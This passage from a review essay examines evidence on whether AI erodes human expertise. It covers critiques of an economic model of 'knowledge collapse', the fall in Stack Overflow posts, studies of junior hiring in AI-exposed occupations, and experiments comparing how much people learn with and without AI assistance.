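In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, which shares its title with Lovett's article, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue that popular summaries overstate the model's results. The model shows that a collapse is possible if people cut their effort sharply enough, and nobody has measured whether they do. It does not prove that AI will destroy human knowledge or that more accurate AI is always worse. Kallel and El Louadi expect large differences between occupations, because doctors and engineers also study to keep their licences and reputations and to avoid being sued.

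They also object that AI already produces general knowledge. Their main example is AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. They say the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI contributes no such knowledge. The extension on synthetic data partly answers this objection because it drops that assumption. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude from the extension that their main results survive, but the calculation above suggests that the most alarming one, the fall in welfare towards zero, may not.

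People might also use the effort AI saves them to work on harder problems and share what they find. AI could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that the same effort teaches others more. Either effect could outweigh the loss of expertise, but Kallel and El Louadi have no measurements of their size.

They also point to a long history of false alarms, starting with Socrates's fear that writing would ruin memory. As they partly concede, this precedent is weaker than it looks, because writing and printing stored and spread the results of reasoning, while AI can do some of the reasoning itself.

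In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for treating everyone as identical and giving each cohort only one period of life. Real communities contain older people who have spent decades in a field and want to pass on what they know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose work helps younger relatives survive. AI advice does not discourage these people from teaching, because they don't teach to solve their own cases. Their teaching would enter the model's equation in the same place as synthetic data, so a fairly small number of them could prevent a collapse.

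In the plateau scenario, however, these are the people who retire without enough successors. Robbins's objection is strong for the next couple of decades, while people who trained before AI are still working. After that, its strength depends on whether younger people have acquired comparable expertise to pass on.

Leaving out generations also makes the model too optimistic in one respect. In the model, the common stock of knowledge shrinks only because the world changes, and each cohort inherits the rest intact. But tacit knowledge can disappear even from a field that has stopped changing, because people cannot learn it from documents alone.

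### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best evidence that AI reduces public sharing comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its weekly posts with those on four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two served Russian and Chinese programmers, who could not officially use ChatGPT. The other two covered university-level and research mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then poor.

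After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, fell by 15% on average relative to the other sites, and by about 25% after six months. Questions alone fell by about 10%, though that estimate is less certain. The site had already been shrinking for years, but the comparison shows that the decline suddenly became much faster there than elsewhere. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, by Burtch and colleagues, used a different method and found a similar drop of about 20% within 15 weeks, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

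Both beginners and experienced users posted less, and the experienced users mainly cut back on answers. The votes that posts received hardly changed, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was displacing good posts as well as bad ones.

Over a longer period, the mix of questions on the site has changed as well as the number. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the site until November 2025, when the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. They also used an AI classifier, checked against human ratings, to sort a sample of Python questions by difficulty. After ChatGPT's release, the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7%.

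The number of advanced questions may have fallen even though their share rose. If Python questions also fell to a fifth of their trend, advanced questions would have fallen to about 72% of theirs (0.2 × 53.8 ÷ 15), a much smaller loss than the headline figure suggests. Most of the missing questions were easy ones, whose answers probably added little to general knowledge. But Han and colleagues point out that beginners have traditionally started with such questions.

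Fewer posts also do not show that programmers know less. They may work out the same answers privately, or with colleagues on a company's internal pages. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the main obstacle to testing the model, because the data look the same whether knowledge has become private or was never produced.

Causes other than AI may have contributed to the decline of a smaller sister site. Questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, which serves developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) points out that a slump in the cryptocurrency market could explain the fall too. The site had also lost many of its experts before AI assistants arrived. The share of accepted answers from its highest-rated users dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022.

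### Could a shortage of experts stall AI?

A loss of expertise would be more dangerous if it also held back AI. Experts would then become scarcer while machines became less able to replace them. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues does not include this possibility, because it treats AI's accuracy as fixed. In the model, when general knowledge disappears, the AI's advice becomes less useful to people but no less accurate.

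In their simplified version of the model, Kallel and El Louadi make AI less reliable as human knowledge shrinks, a link the original lacks. They call an eventual decline in the quality of AI's advice the theory's most distinctive prediction, but only their version predicts it. The original model could still be right if AI's advice never got worse.

The loss of human expertise could plausibly feed on itself because companies train language models on large amounts of human writing, then improve them with examples and ratings from people, including experts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that a model that draws people away from public websites reduces the material for training its successors. They take OpenAI's partnerships with Stack Overflow and Reddit as a sign of how valuable this material is. Companies can also learn from their users' conversations, which may replace some of what public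 websites supplied, but only for the company that owns them.

AI-written text can only partly replace human writing as training data. When developers train a model repeatedly on the output of earlier versions, it can lose accuracy and variety, an effect known as model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models people who can do a task themselves, hand it to AI or not do it. The harm to social welfare depends on how much reason people have to do the task without AI and on how severe model collapse is, which depends on how much AI-written material ends up in later training.

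Developers can avoid this problem in fields where a computer can check the answers. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and more recent systems that prove theorems using software to verify each step. Such systems can make millions of attempts and learn from the successful ones without an expert to mark them. A shortage of mathematicians or programmers would therefore do little to stop AI from improving at formal proofs or at code that automatic tests can check.

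Programming is also where the feedback should have appeared first, because public discussion fell so steeply there. Han and colleagues found that easy questions kept disappearing from Stack Overflow for three years. Some of them should have returned if AI had become worse at answering programmers' questions. Habit might explain part of this, and companies could still train on the old posts, but the pattern does not suggest that AI was running short of programming knowledge.

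Research judgement is harder to train in this way. No program can check whether a question is worth five years of work, and the answer may take that long to emerge. Developers can ask experts to grade an AI's research proposals, or wait to see which ones produce useful results. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI-generated material to be least informative where checking is slow or expensive. If AI stalls at research judgement, it will have stalled at work that it still needs humans to teach it.

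Even then, a shortage of experts is unlikely to start the stall. In the illustrative field described earlier, halving intake for ten years reduced the number of experts by at most a sixth, and only after a long delay. AI companies probably need only a small part of each profession to write examples and grade answers, and they can outbid other employers for those experts. Robbins complains, without giving figures, that the people who build and evaluate AI systems are already overwhelmingly young. If that is right, AI has come this far without much help from the most experienced people.

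A shortage could still make an existing stall last longer, especially if the remaining experts become worse teachers. A scientist who learned a field largely from AI may share the AI's blind spots and approve its mistakes. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a related loop, in which an AI learns from people's beliefs and then influences them. In the model, if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably helps people learn across a broad range of conditions. Specialised systems that learn from people close to each topic do help. The model does not cover expert graders, but AI companies could check for the same problem by testing whether graders who trained with AI miss more planted errors than those who trained before it.

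## Is AI already reducing junior jobs?

American employers are hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI. Studies in Britain and Sweden suggest the same is happening there. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused, because remote work spread through many of the same occupations shortly before it began.

The best-known figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP's records to track employment by age and occupation after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of people the same age in less exposed ones. An occupation counts as exposed if a language model could do many of its tasks, whether or not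 anyone uses one for them. An August 2026 update extended the analysis to June 2026 and put the relative fall at 19% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

### What does a relative fall of 19% mean?

The 19% is the gap between young people's actual employment in exposed occupations and what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the start, there were about 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been at the faster rate. About half of that shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

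The rise from 13% to 19% exaggerates how fast the gap widened, because the economists changed their measure. The 13% came from a statistical model that removed shocks affecting whole firms. The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the simpler measure they now prefer, so it widened by four points in eleven months.

The summary accompanying the update is titled *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*. Both claims can be true because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment among experienced workers in exposed jobs kept pace with everyone else's.

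Young people's total employment barely fell either. About 57% of them worked in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations in 2022, so an 11% fall there took about six points off the total, and growth in other jobs restored about four. The plateau scenario depends on which jobs young people hold rather than on how many are employed.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young workers. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, whether or not those jobs are exposed to AI.

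Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude, its AI system, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. It didn't fall in the same way where users mostly get Claude's help with their own work, although newer usage data make that second result less clear. This fits the idea that AI takes over beginners' tasks, but the economists say their figures describe a pattern and do not measure AI's effect.

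### Do firms hire fewer juniors after adopting AI?

A firm can employ people in exposed occupations without using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for firms that had adopted it. Seniority-biased technological change reduces demand for junior workers more than for senior ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger searched almost 200 million American job advertisements for posts dedicated to bringing generative AI into a firm's work, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised one. They then tracked junior and senior employment using LinkedIn résumés covering about 65 million workers.

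By March 2025, the study had identified 10,433 AI adopters among 281,000 firms. The adopters were mostly large and accounted for about 16% of jobs in the data. Junior employment followed similar paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023, junior employment fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no similar change in trend.

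Here too, the fall came mostly from slower hiring. Fewer juniors left the adopting firms than before, and slightly more were promoted. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in these firms' ads for junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that firms were making junior jobs more demanding by replacing those tasks with senior ones.

Junior employment started to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it, so automation alone doesn't easily explain the decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do these jobs soon. They can't test this with their data, but if they are right, some of the damage to training has come from forecasts about AI. They add that hiring could recover if firms have overestimated what AI will soon do.

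Bouke Klein Teeselink's 2025 study of British firms found a smaller difference between junior and senior staff. At firms highly exposed to AI, total employment fell by 4.5% and junior posts by 5.8%. These are counts of posts, so it's unclear whether firms dismissed people or stopped replacing those who left. The study also relies on exposure to AI, which makes it closer to the Canaries papers than to Hosseini and Lichtinger's.

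Government records avoid the possible bias in LinkedIn profiles and in ADP's list of clients. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses records that link American employers to their workers, grouped by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because of fewer hires. In Sweden, according to an article in ProMarket, hiring of people aged 22 to 25 fell at highly exposed employers, while departures changed only about a quarter as much. Swedish law restricts dismissals, so one would expect employers there to cut back by hiring less, whatever the cause.

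### Could remote work explain the fall?

Remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and teach, which gives employers a reason to prefer experienced people. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tests this explanation for the fall in junior hiring, using 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The share of new hires going to juniors has dropped 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the paper.

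The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the rankings were identical. In a study that measures only AI exposure, the effects of remote work can therefore look like effects of AI.

Lambert and Schindler found that the decline in junior workers' share of new hires was tied more closely to remote work than to AI exposure. When they looked at AI exposure alone, the share had fallen by about five points more in highly exposed occupations than in barely exposed ones. Remote work alone gave about the same result. When they put both into one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

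Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire relatively fewer juniors than other firms with a similar mix of occupations. A study of engineers by Emanuel and her co-authors found that juniors got more feedback when they sat near colleagues. Lambert and Schindler cite the same team's estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019.

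If remote work is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring, there could still be a shortage of future experts. Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting fall would deplete the supply of experienced workers. But the shortage would be easier to fix, because firms could bring juniors into the office or learn to manage them better remotely. In the plateau scenario, cheap AI would keep doing juniors' work even if firms made these changes.

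Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran Lambert and Schindler's test as closely as they could on the ADP payroll data. Unlike Lambert and Schindler, they found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after allowing for remote work. "Junior" is defined by age in the payroll data and by type of post in the résumés, but neither team has shown that this difference explains the disagreement.

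### Is unemployment rising among graduates?

If AI were shutting many graduates out of work, their unemployment should have risen faster than other people's. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase among recent American graduates. The Economic Policy Institute notes in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The institute takes this as a sign that AI is probably not what is weakening the job market.

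Employers' hiring plans look better than one might expect from the ADP figures. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a spring 2026 survey in which employers planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before. In the same survey the previous autumn, employers had planned a 2.4% cut.

These findings count strongly against a general collapse in work for graduates, but they are weaker evidence about training, because a graduate who can't find a junior analyst job and becomes a barista still counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026 and underemployment (working in a job that does not usually need a degree) at 42%. Underemployment was common long before ChatGPT, so its level is weak evidence about AI's effect. To test the plateau scenario, researchers would need to follow graduates into particular occupations.

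Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Rost and Stephany describe a study of 110 economies that found a relative fall in job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI, but the fall was not significantly larger for juniors than for seniors. A study of workers aged 20 to 29 in Germany found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and employment after allowing for remote work and the recession. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

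### Which test would separate the causes?

Interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic are two more candidates. American interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily in the pandemic then cut back. Each cause should leave a different pattern:

| Possible cause | Where junior hiring should fall most | How the fall should develop |
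|---|---|---|
| AI | Jobs whose routine tasks AI can do, at home or in the office | Grows as AI improves and more firms adopt it |
| Remote work | Jobs that people can do from home, even if AI is little use in them | Starts before ChatGPT and eases where juniors return to the office |
| Interest rates | Businesses that are sensitive to the cost of borrowing | Eases after rates come down |
| Over-hiring | Employers that grew most during the pandemic | Stops once employment is back on its earlier path |

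Iscenko and Curto Millet argued in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) that interest rates explain the fall in junior jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that allowing for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed their results, although their measure predates 2020 and works best for industries that produce goods. Stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

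Over-hiring explains part of the fall. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since dropped about 30 points from that peak. The first 13 points of the drop reversed the pandemic rise, and the other 17 came after November 2022 and took employment well below its old relative level. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference, so a slump in the technology industry can't account for the rest.

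Education is harder to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 points to 9. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Something other than AI may be hurting young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so allowing for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. The true figure could lie anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

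Researchers can try to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work by studying jobs that are exposed to AI but mostly can't be done from home, such as bank teller, bookkeeping clerk and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment also grew more slowly in these jobs. This suggests that remote work isn't the whole explanation, but it is only modest evidence for the plateau scenario, because clerical work was shrinking before ChatGPT and few clerks are training to become experts.

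Comparing firms would be more informative, but the existing comparisons may mix the effects of AI and remote work. Firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt generative AI, so Lambert and Schindler's remote employers may also be early users of AI, and Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters may be unusually likely to have remote staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger control for any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally, but this doesn't remove the effect of remote work if it mainly harms juniors. The timing supports their case, because junior employment at adopters shows no unusual fall in the two years before the firm advertised its first AI job, and starts to drop about six months afterwards.

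A better study would compare four groups of firms: those that only adopted AI, those that only went remote, those that did both and those that did neither. Ideally, some firms would have got AI earlier than others for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans, such as a supplier's order of delivery. AI and remote work may also reinforce each other's effects. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post on the newsletter Forked Lightning, the Harvard economist David Deming suggests that remote work turned routine office tasks into digital material a machine could handle. If so, junior hiring should fall furthest at firms that did both.

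Deming also notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, before ChatGPT. That rules out AI as the cause of the initial decline, but not of later ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have become less certain about when AI began to affect hiring. According to 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, they acknowledged in a February 2026 follow-up that the effect might have started as late as 2024.

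Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms to avoid the problem of overlapping causes. All the managers imagined needing extra capacity long term. Some, chosen at random, were told the work was standardised, and the others that it was complex, requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers in the complex group were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. Since only the type of work differed, remote work and interest rates can't explain this.

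The experiment measures what managers say they would do, which may differ from what they do. Before it began, the managers also said they expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced people to oversee AI would rise, but the managers expected to hire fewer experienced people too.

AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American occupations, most likely by less than the headline 19%. The evidence that it has done so across whole economies is much weaker. A US Census Bureau survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data for the same period. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in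 education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey.

### From fewer jobs to fewer experts

If entry to the illustrative field described earlier fell by 19% for ten years and careers lasted 30 years, the field would eventually have about 6% fewer experts than it would otherwise have had. With the actual fall of 11%, it would have about 4% fewer than today. These losses are small for a whole profession. They would be larger in a field that AI had hit harder or for longer, and smaller if some of the missing beginners learned the work elsewhere.

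Nobody knows how many young people have lost the chance to train in these professions. The ADP sample follows a fixed set of firms, most of them fairly large, so a young programmer who joins a start-up isn't counted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Americans have been founding many more businesses than before the pandemic, and worry that some of the missing jobs have moved to these new firms. A graduate could also enter the profession after three years of unrelated work, which would only delay her training.

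Researchers could answer part of the question by using résumés to follow graduates who entered the job market just before and just after AI reached their occupation. They could then compare how many in each group held senior posts ten years later. Job titles alone would not be enough, because employers short of experts may promote less capable people. Titles and job counts also don't show how good people's mentors were, which is what matters in Ide's model. Researchers would therefore also need to test whether the graduates can do difficult work without AI. Those who entered in 2023 will not reach the ten-year mark until 2033.

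## Do people who work with AI learn less?

A junior who keeps her job may still learn less from it if AI does the parts she would have learned from. Studies of this question often measure three different effects: beginners never acquiring a skill, experts losing one, and people doing worse only because a familiar tool is missing. A driver used to satellite navigation, for example, may get lost on her first day without it but soon manage again.

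Never acquiring a skill matters most for the plateau scenario. To measure any of the three, researchers have to take the AI away and test how people perform, because a rise in output while people are using the AI doesn't show whether they are learning.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to do two small tasks with Trio, a code library they had never used. More than half had programmed for at least seven years. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

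The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. If the quiz measures learning, the AI group learned about a quarter less. They finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance. The time saving was small partly because some of them spent over 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when checking AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

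They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Handed over the whole job | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began by themselves, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
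| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

People in the top three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. But each row averages only about four people. They also chose their own way of working, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

Engineer's Codex, a programming newsletter, objects that a quiz right after a 35-minute exercise doesn't measure skill, which builds over months. Someone who went on to use Trio every day might soon catch up. The blog post *Skill tax of AI coding*, by smbadiwe, adds that the programmers received a flat fee and would never have to maintain the code, so they had little reason to understand it. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which encourages people to delegate to the AI, though many employers give the same instruction.

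### Schoolwork

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known school experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school during four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints but did not reveal the answer, and a control group practised without AI. All the pupils then sat a test without AI.

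KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems than the control group and did about as well on the test. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so they had no reason to change their habits.

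The experiment took place in one school, and students took the test in the same session as the practice. The plain chatbot already had the practice questions, which made copying unusually easy.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed pupils for much longer but did not run an experiment. They had up to 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county, where the share of pupils using AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. They compared each pupil's marks before and after the month the pupil first used AI, with pupils who never used AI as the control group.

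Six months after they started using AI, pupils got 18% higher marks for homework and finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their marks in monthly exams without AI were 20% lower. The loss built up more slowly in the entrance exams for high school and university, which cover several years of material. Among pupils who had used AI for two years or more, it reached 24% in the high school exam and 18% in the university exam.

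Before adopting AI, users had almost the same marks as the control group. Monthly exam marks then fell by about 30% among pupils who used AI for at least five hours a week, and by 5% among those who used it for an hour or less. Both facts suggest that AI did some harm, but the size of the loss is hard to explain. Homework time fell by only 5 to 6% of total study time, while exam marks fell by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil into the bottom tenth. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practice teaches more per hour than other study, and that pupils probably used AI for other schoolwork too.

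Some pupils might have started using AI when they were already losing interest in school, and done worse for both reasons. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI had a fall that large. The two-year figures are weaker, because few pupils had started using AI by mid-2023. Across all users, including recent ones, the loss in the entrance exams was 5 to 7%.

### Trials in which people learned more

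Strömberg and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Kestin and colleagues (2025) on first-year physics students at Harvard. Those students learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor than from a class that used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of only listening. The comparison was demanding because the alternative was good human teaching. But the students were highly motivated, and the tutor was designed specifically for teaching.

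Ordinary chatbots can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay under supervision, with or without AI. The students then took one test immediately and another a week later, both without AI. Those who had used AI for the essay did better on both tests. They had also spent less of their time drafting and more of it reading. The benefit was larger for students who asked the AI for explanations, and there was no benefit for those who had it write their text.

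In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, although they spent less time and typed less. In a second experiment, people who practised with the tool did no better than people who only saw an AI-written cover letter they couldn't edit. The improvement seems to have come from seeing a good example. A textbook could also provide one, but AI can tailor it to each reader.

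A trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2026) with about 100 law students is harder to interpret. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start of a legal analysis or only to edit it at the end. Those who used it from the start did better later, even without it, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*, the American Arbitration Association's interview with Schwarcz. Because both groups used AI, the trial can't show how students would have done without any. The students who used AI from the start may also have understood those particular legal materials better without becoming better at legal reasoning.

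AI can also help the teacher. The Slow Panic's *The Apprenticeship Cliff* describes a randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, a tool that suggests a human tutor's next step, such as asking a guiding question. Pupils whose tutors had it were more likely to master the topic. If senior staff could use such a tool with their juniors, they might teach more people in the same time, which in Ide's model is necessary for AI to speed up the spread of skill.

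### Learning on the job

Workplace studies come closer to the training that the plateau scenario puts at risk. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the customer service study cited in *Borrowed expertise*, examines a software firm that gave groups of staff an assistant based on GPT-3 at different times. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers, and staff resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. When it was unavailable, staff who had used it kept part of the gain, and those who had followed its suggestions most closely learned the most.

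So people can learn from answers a machine gives them. But the agents were learning what to say to a customer, and the suggested reply was an example of that, much like the cover letter in Lira's experiment. A pupil who copies the solution to an equation, however, sees the result without practising how to find it. The agents also faced a fairly stable set of problems, so a reply learned one week was still useful the next. Research offers fewer chances to learn from answers in this way.

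The most relevant trial so far is in patent law, a profession with long training. David Autor and colleagues studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. According to the trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), the treatment group learned to use a specialised AI tool and then had it for both their daily work and the test tasks. The newsletter The Signal reports in *Human Advancement* (2026) that AI raised the quality of their work by 0.38 standard deviations after 90 days, and that juniors gained most.

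When the lawyers then worked without AI, the treated group still did better than the control group, by 0.32 standard deviations. Senior lawyers kept a gain of 0.45. Among juniors, the treated group had more good performers and more poor ones than the control group. The researchers suggest that people may need basic expertise before they can turn AI's help into lasting skill.

If that is right, studies of experienced staff make AI look safer for beginners than it is. But the trial doesn't show that juniors got worse on average, and its 133 participants form small groups once divided by seniority and treatment. The larger number of good juniors also matters, because a profession that promotes only its best juniors could keep a supply of experts even if many others learned less. It would have to identify the best ones, though, which would be difficult from work they had done with AI.

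### Lost skill or missing tool?

The study of endoscopists that Lovett cites is the main evidence that experts can lose a skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI in Poland, before and after four medical centres introduced an AI system that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The Decoder notes that all 19 doctors were experienced.

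In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

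The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a heavier workload or another change in the same months could explain part of the fall. With only 19 doctors, a few who became less careful could also move the average. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog, reports that doctors didn't find significantly more adenomas with AI than before it arrived. So the centres may have risked deskilling without a clear benefit to patients, although other trials have found that AI increases detection.

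Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors might not have lost skill. A doctor who expects a box to appear around each growth may search the screen less carefully when no box appears, even though she can still recognise everything she could before. Researchers could test this by withholding the system for several weeks. If detection recovered within days, the doctors had only needed to readjust to working without it. A slow recovery would suggest they had lost skill and were rebuilding it.

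In randomised trials with 1,222 people, participants who had used AI for about ten minutes did worse on later problems without it and were quicker to give up. Ten minutes is hardly long enough to forget how to do arithmetic or understand a text, so a more likely reason is that they had come to expect instant answers. If that expectation became a habit, beginners could learn less over several years because they would give up on the problems that teach the most.

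In other cases people's skills neither improve nor decline. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background did data science tasks better with AI, but not after they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while she has it on. That is fine for a consultant who never needed to become a data scientist, but a trainee data scientist who worked this way for months would learn little.

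### Asking for answers or for explanations

In most of these studies, how people used AI explains more about how much they learned than whether they used it. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned when they asked about concepts, and the students in Contractor and Reyes's study learned when they asked for explanations. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of the Chinese pupils finished homework faster than any pupil without AI could, which suggests they were copying answers. The minority who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI also got similar exam marks to them.

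The weakness of all three comparisons is that people chose how to use the tool. In the Chinese data, pupils who kept up their homework time did not have better marks before AI, but they may have had stricter parents. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) finds that changes in how German ninth-graders asked an AI for help predicted their later results without it, but these pupils also chose how to ask.

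The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence, since the researchers decided who got which tool. Both versions used GPT-4, and only the one that gave away answers harmed learning. But the hint-giving version differed from the plain one by more than one instruction, and students who used it did no better than those who practiced without AI. So withholding answers can probably prevent harm, but does not guarantee that people learn more.

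The best time to use AI is less clear. *The Effortless Trap* (2026), which proposes a method for designing lessons, advises teachers to keep AI out of the first hard attempt and the final test, and to allow restricted AI in between. But the law students seem to have benefited from using it at the start. Both could be right if the early stage involves different kinds of work. A student who uses AI to find her way through unfamiliar cases may still do the difficult reasoning herself, but if AI solves her first equation, she gets no practice at solving it.

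Few beginners at work can choose freely between asking AI for an answer and asking it for an explanation. A trainee with a deadline has good reason to ask for the finished analysis, and a tool that gives hints would help her learn only if her firm accepted slower work.

### Do newer systems change the result?

The studies tested very different systems, mostly for short periods:

| Study | AI system | Time with AI before the unaided test |
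|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Part of a 90-minute session |
| Contractor and Reyes | Off-the-shelf generative AI | One essay, with a second test a week later |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Part of one legal exercise |
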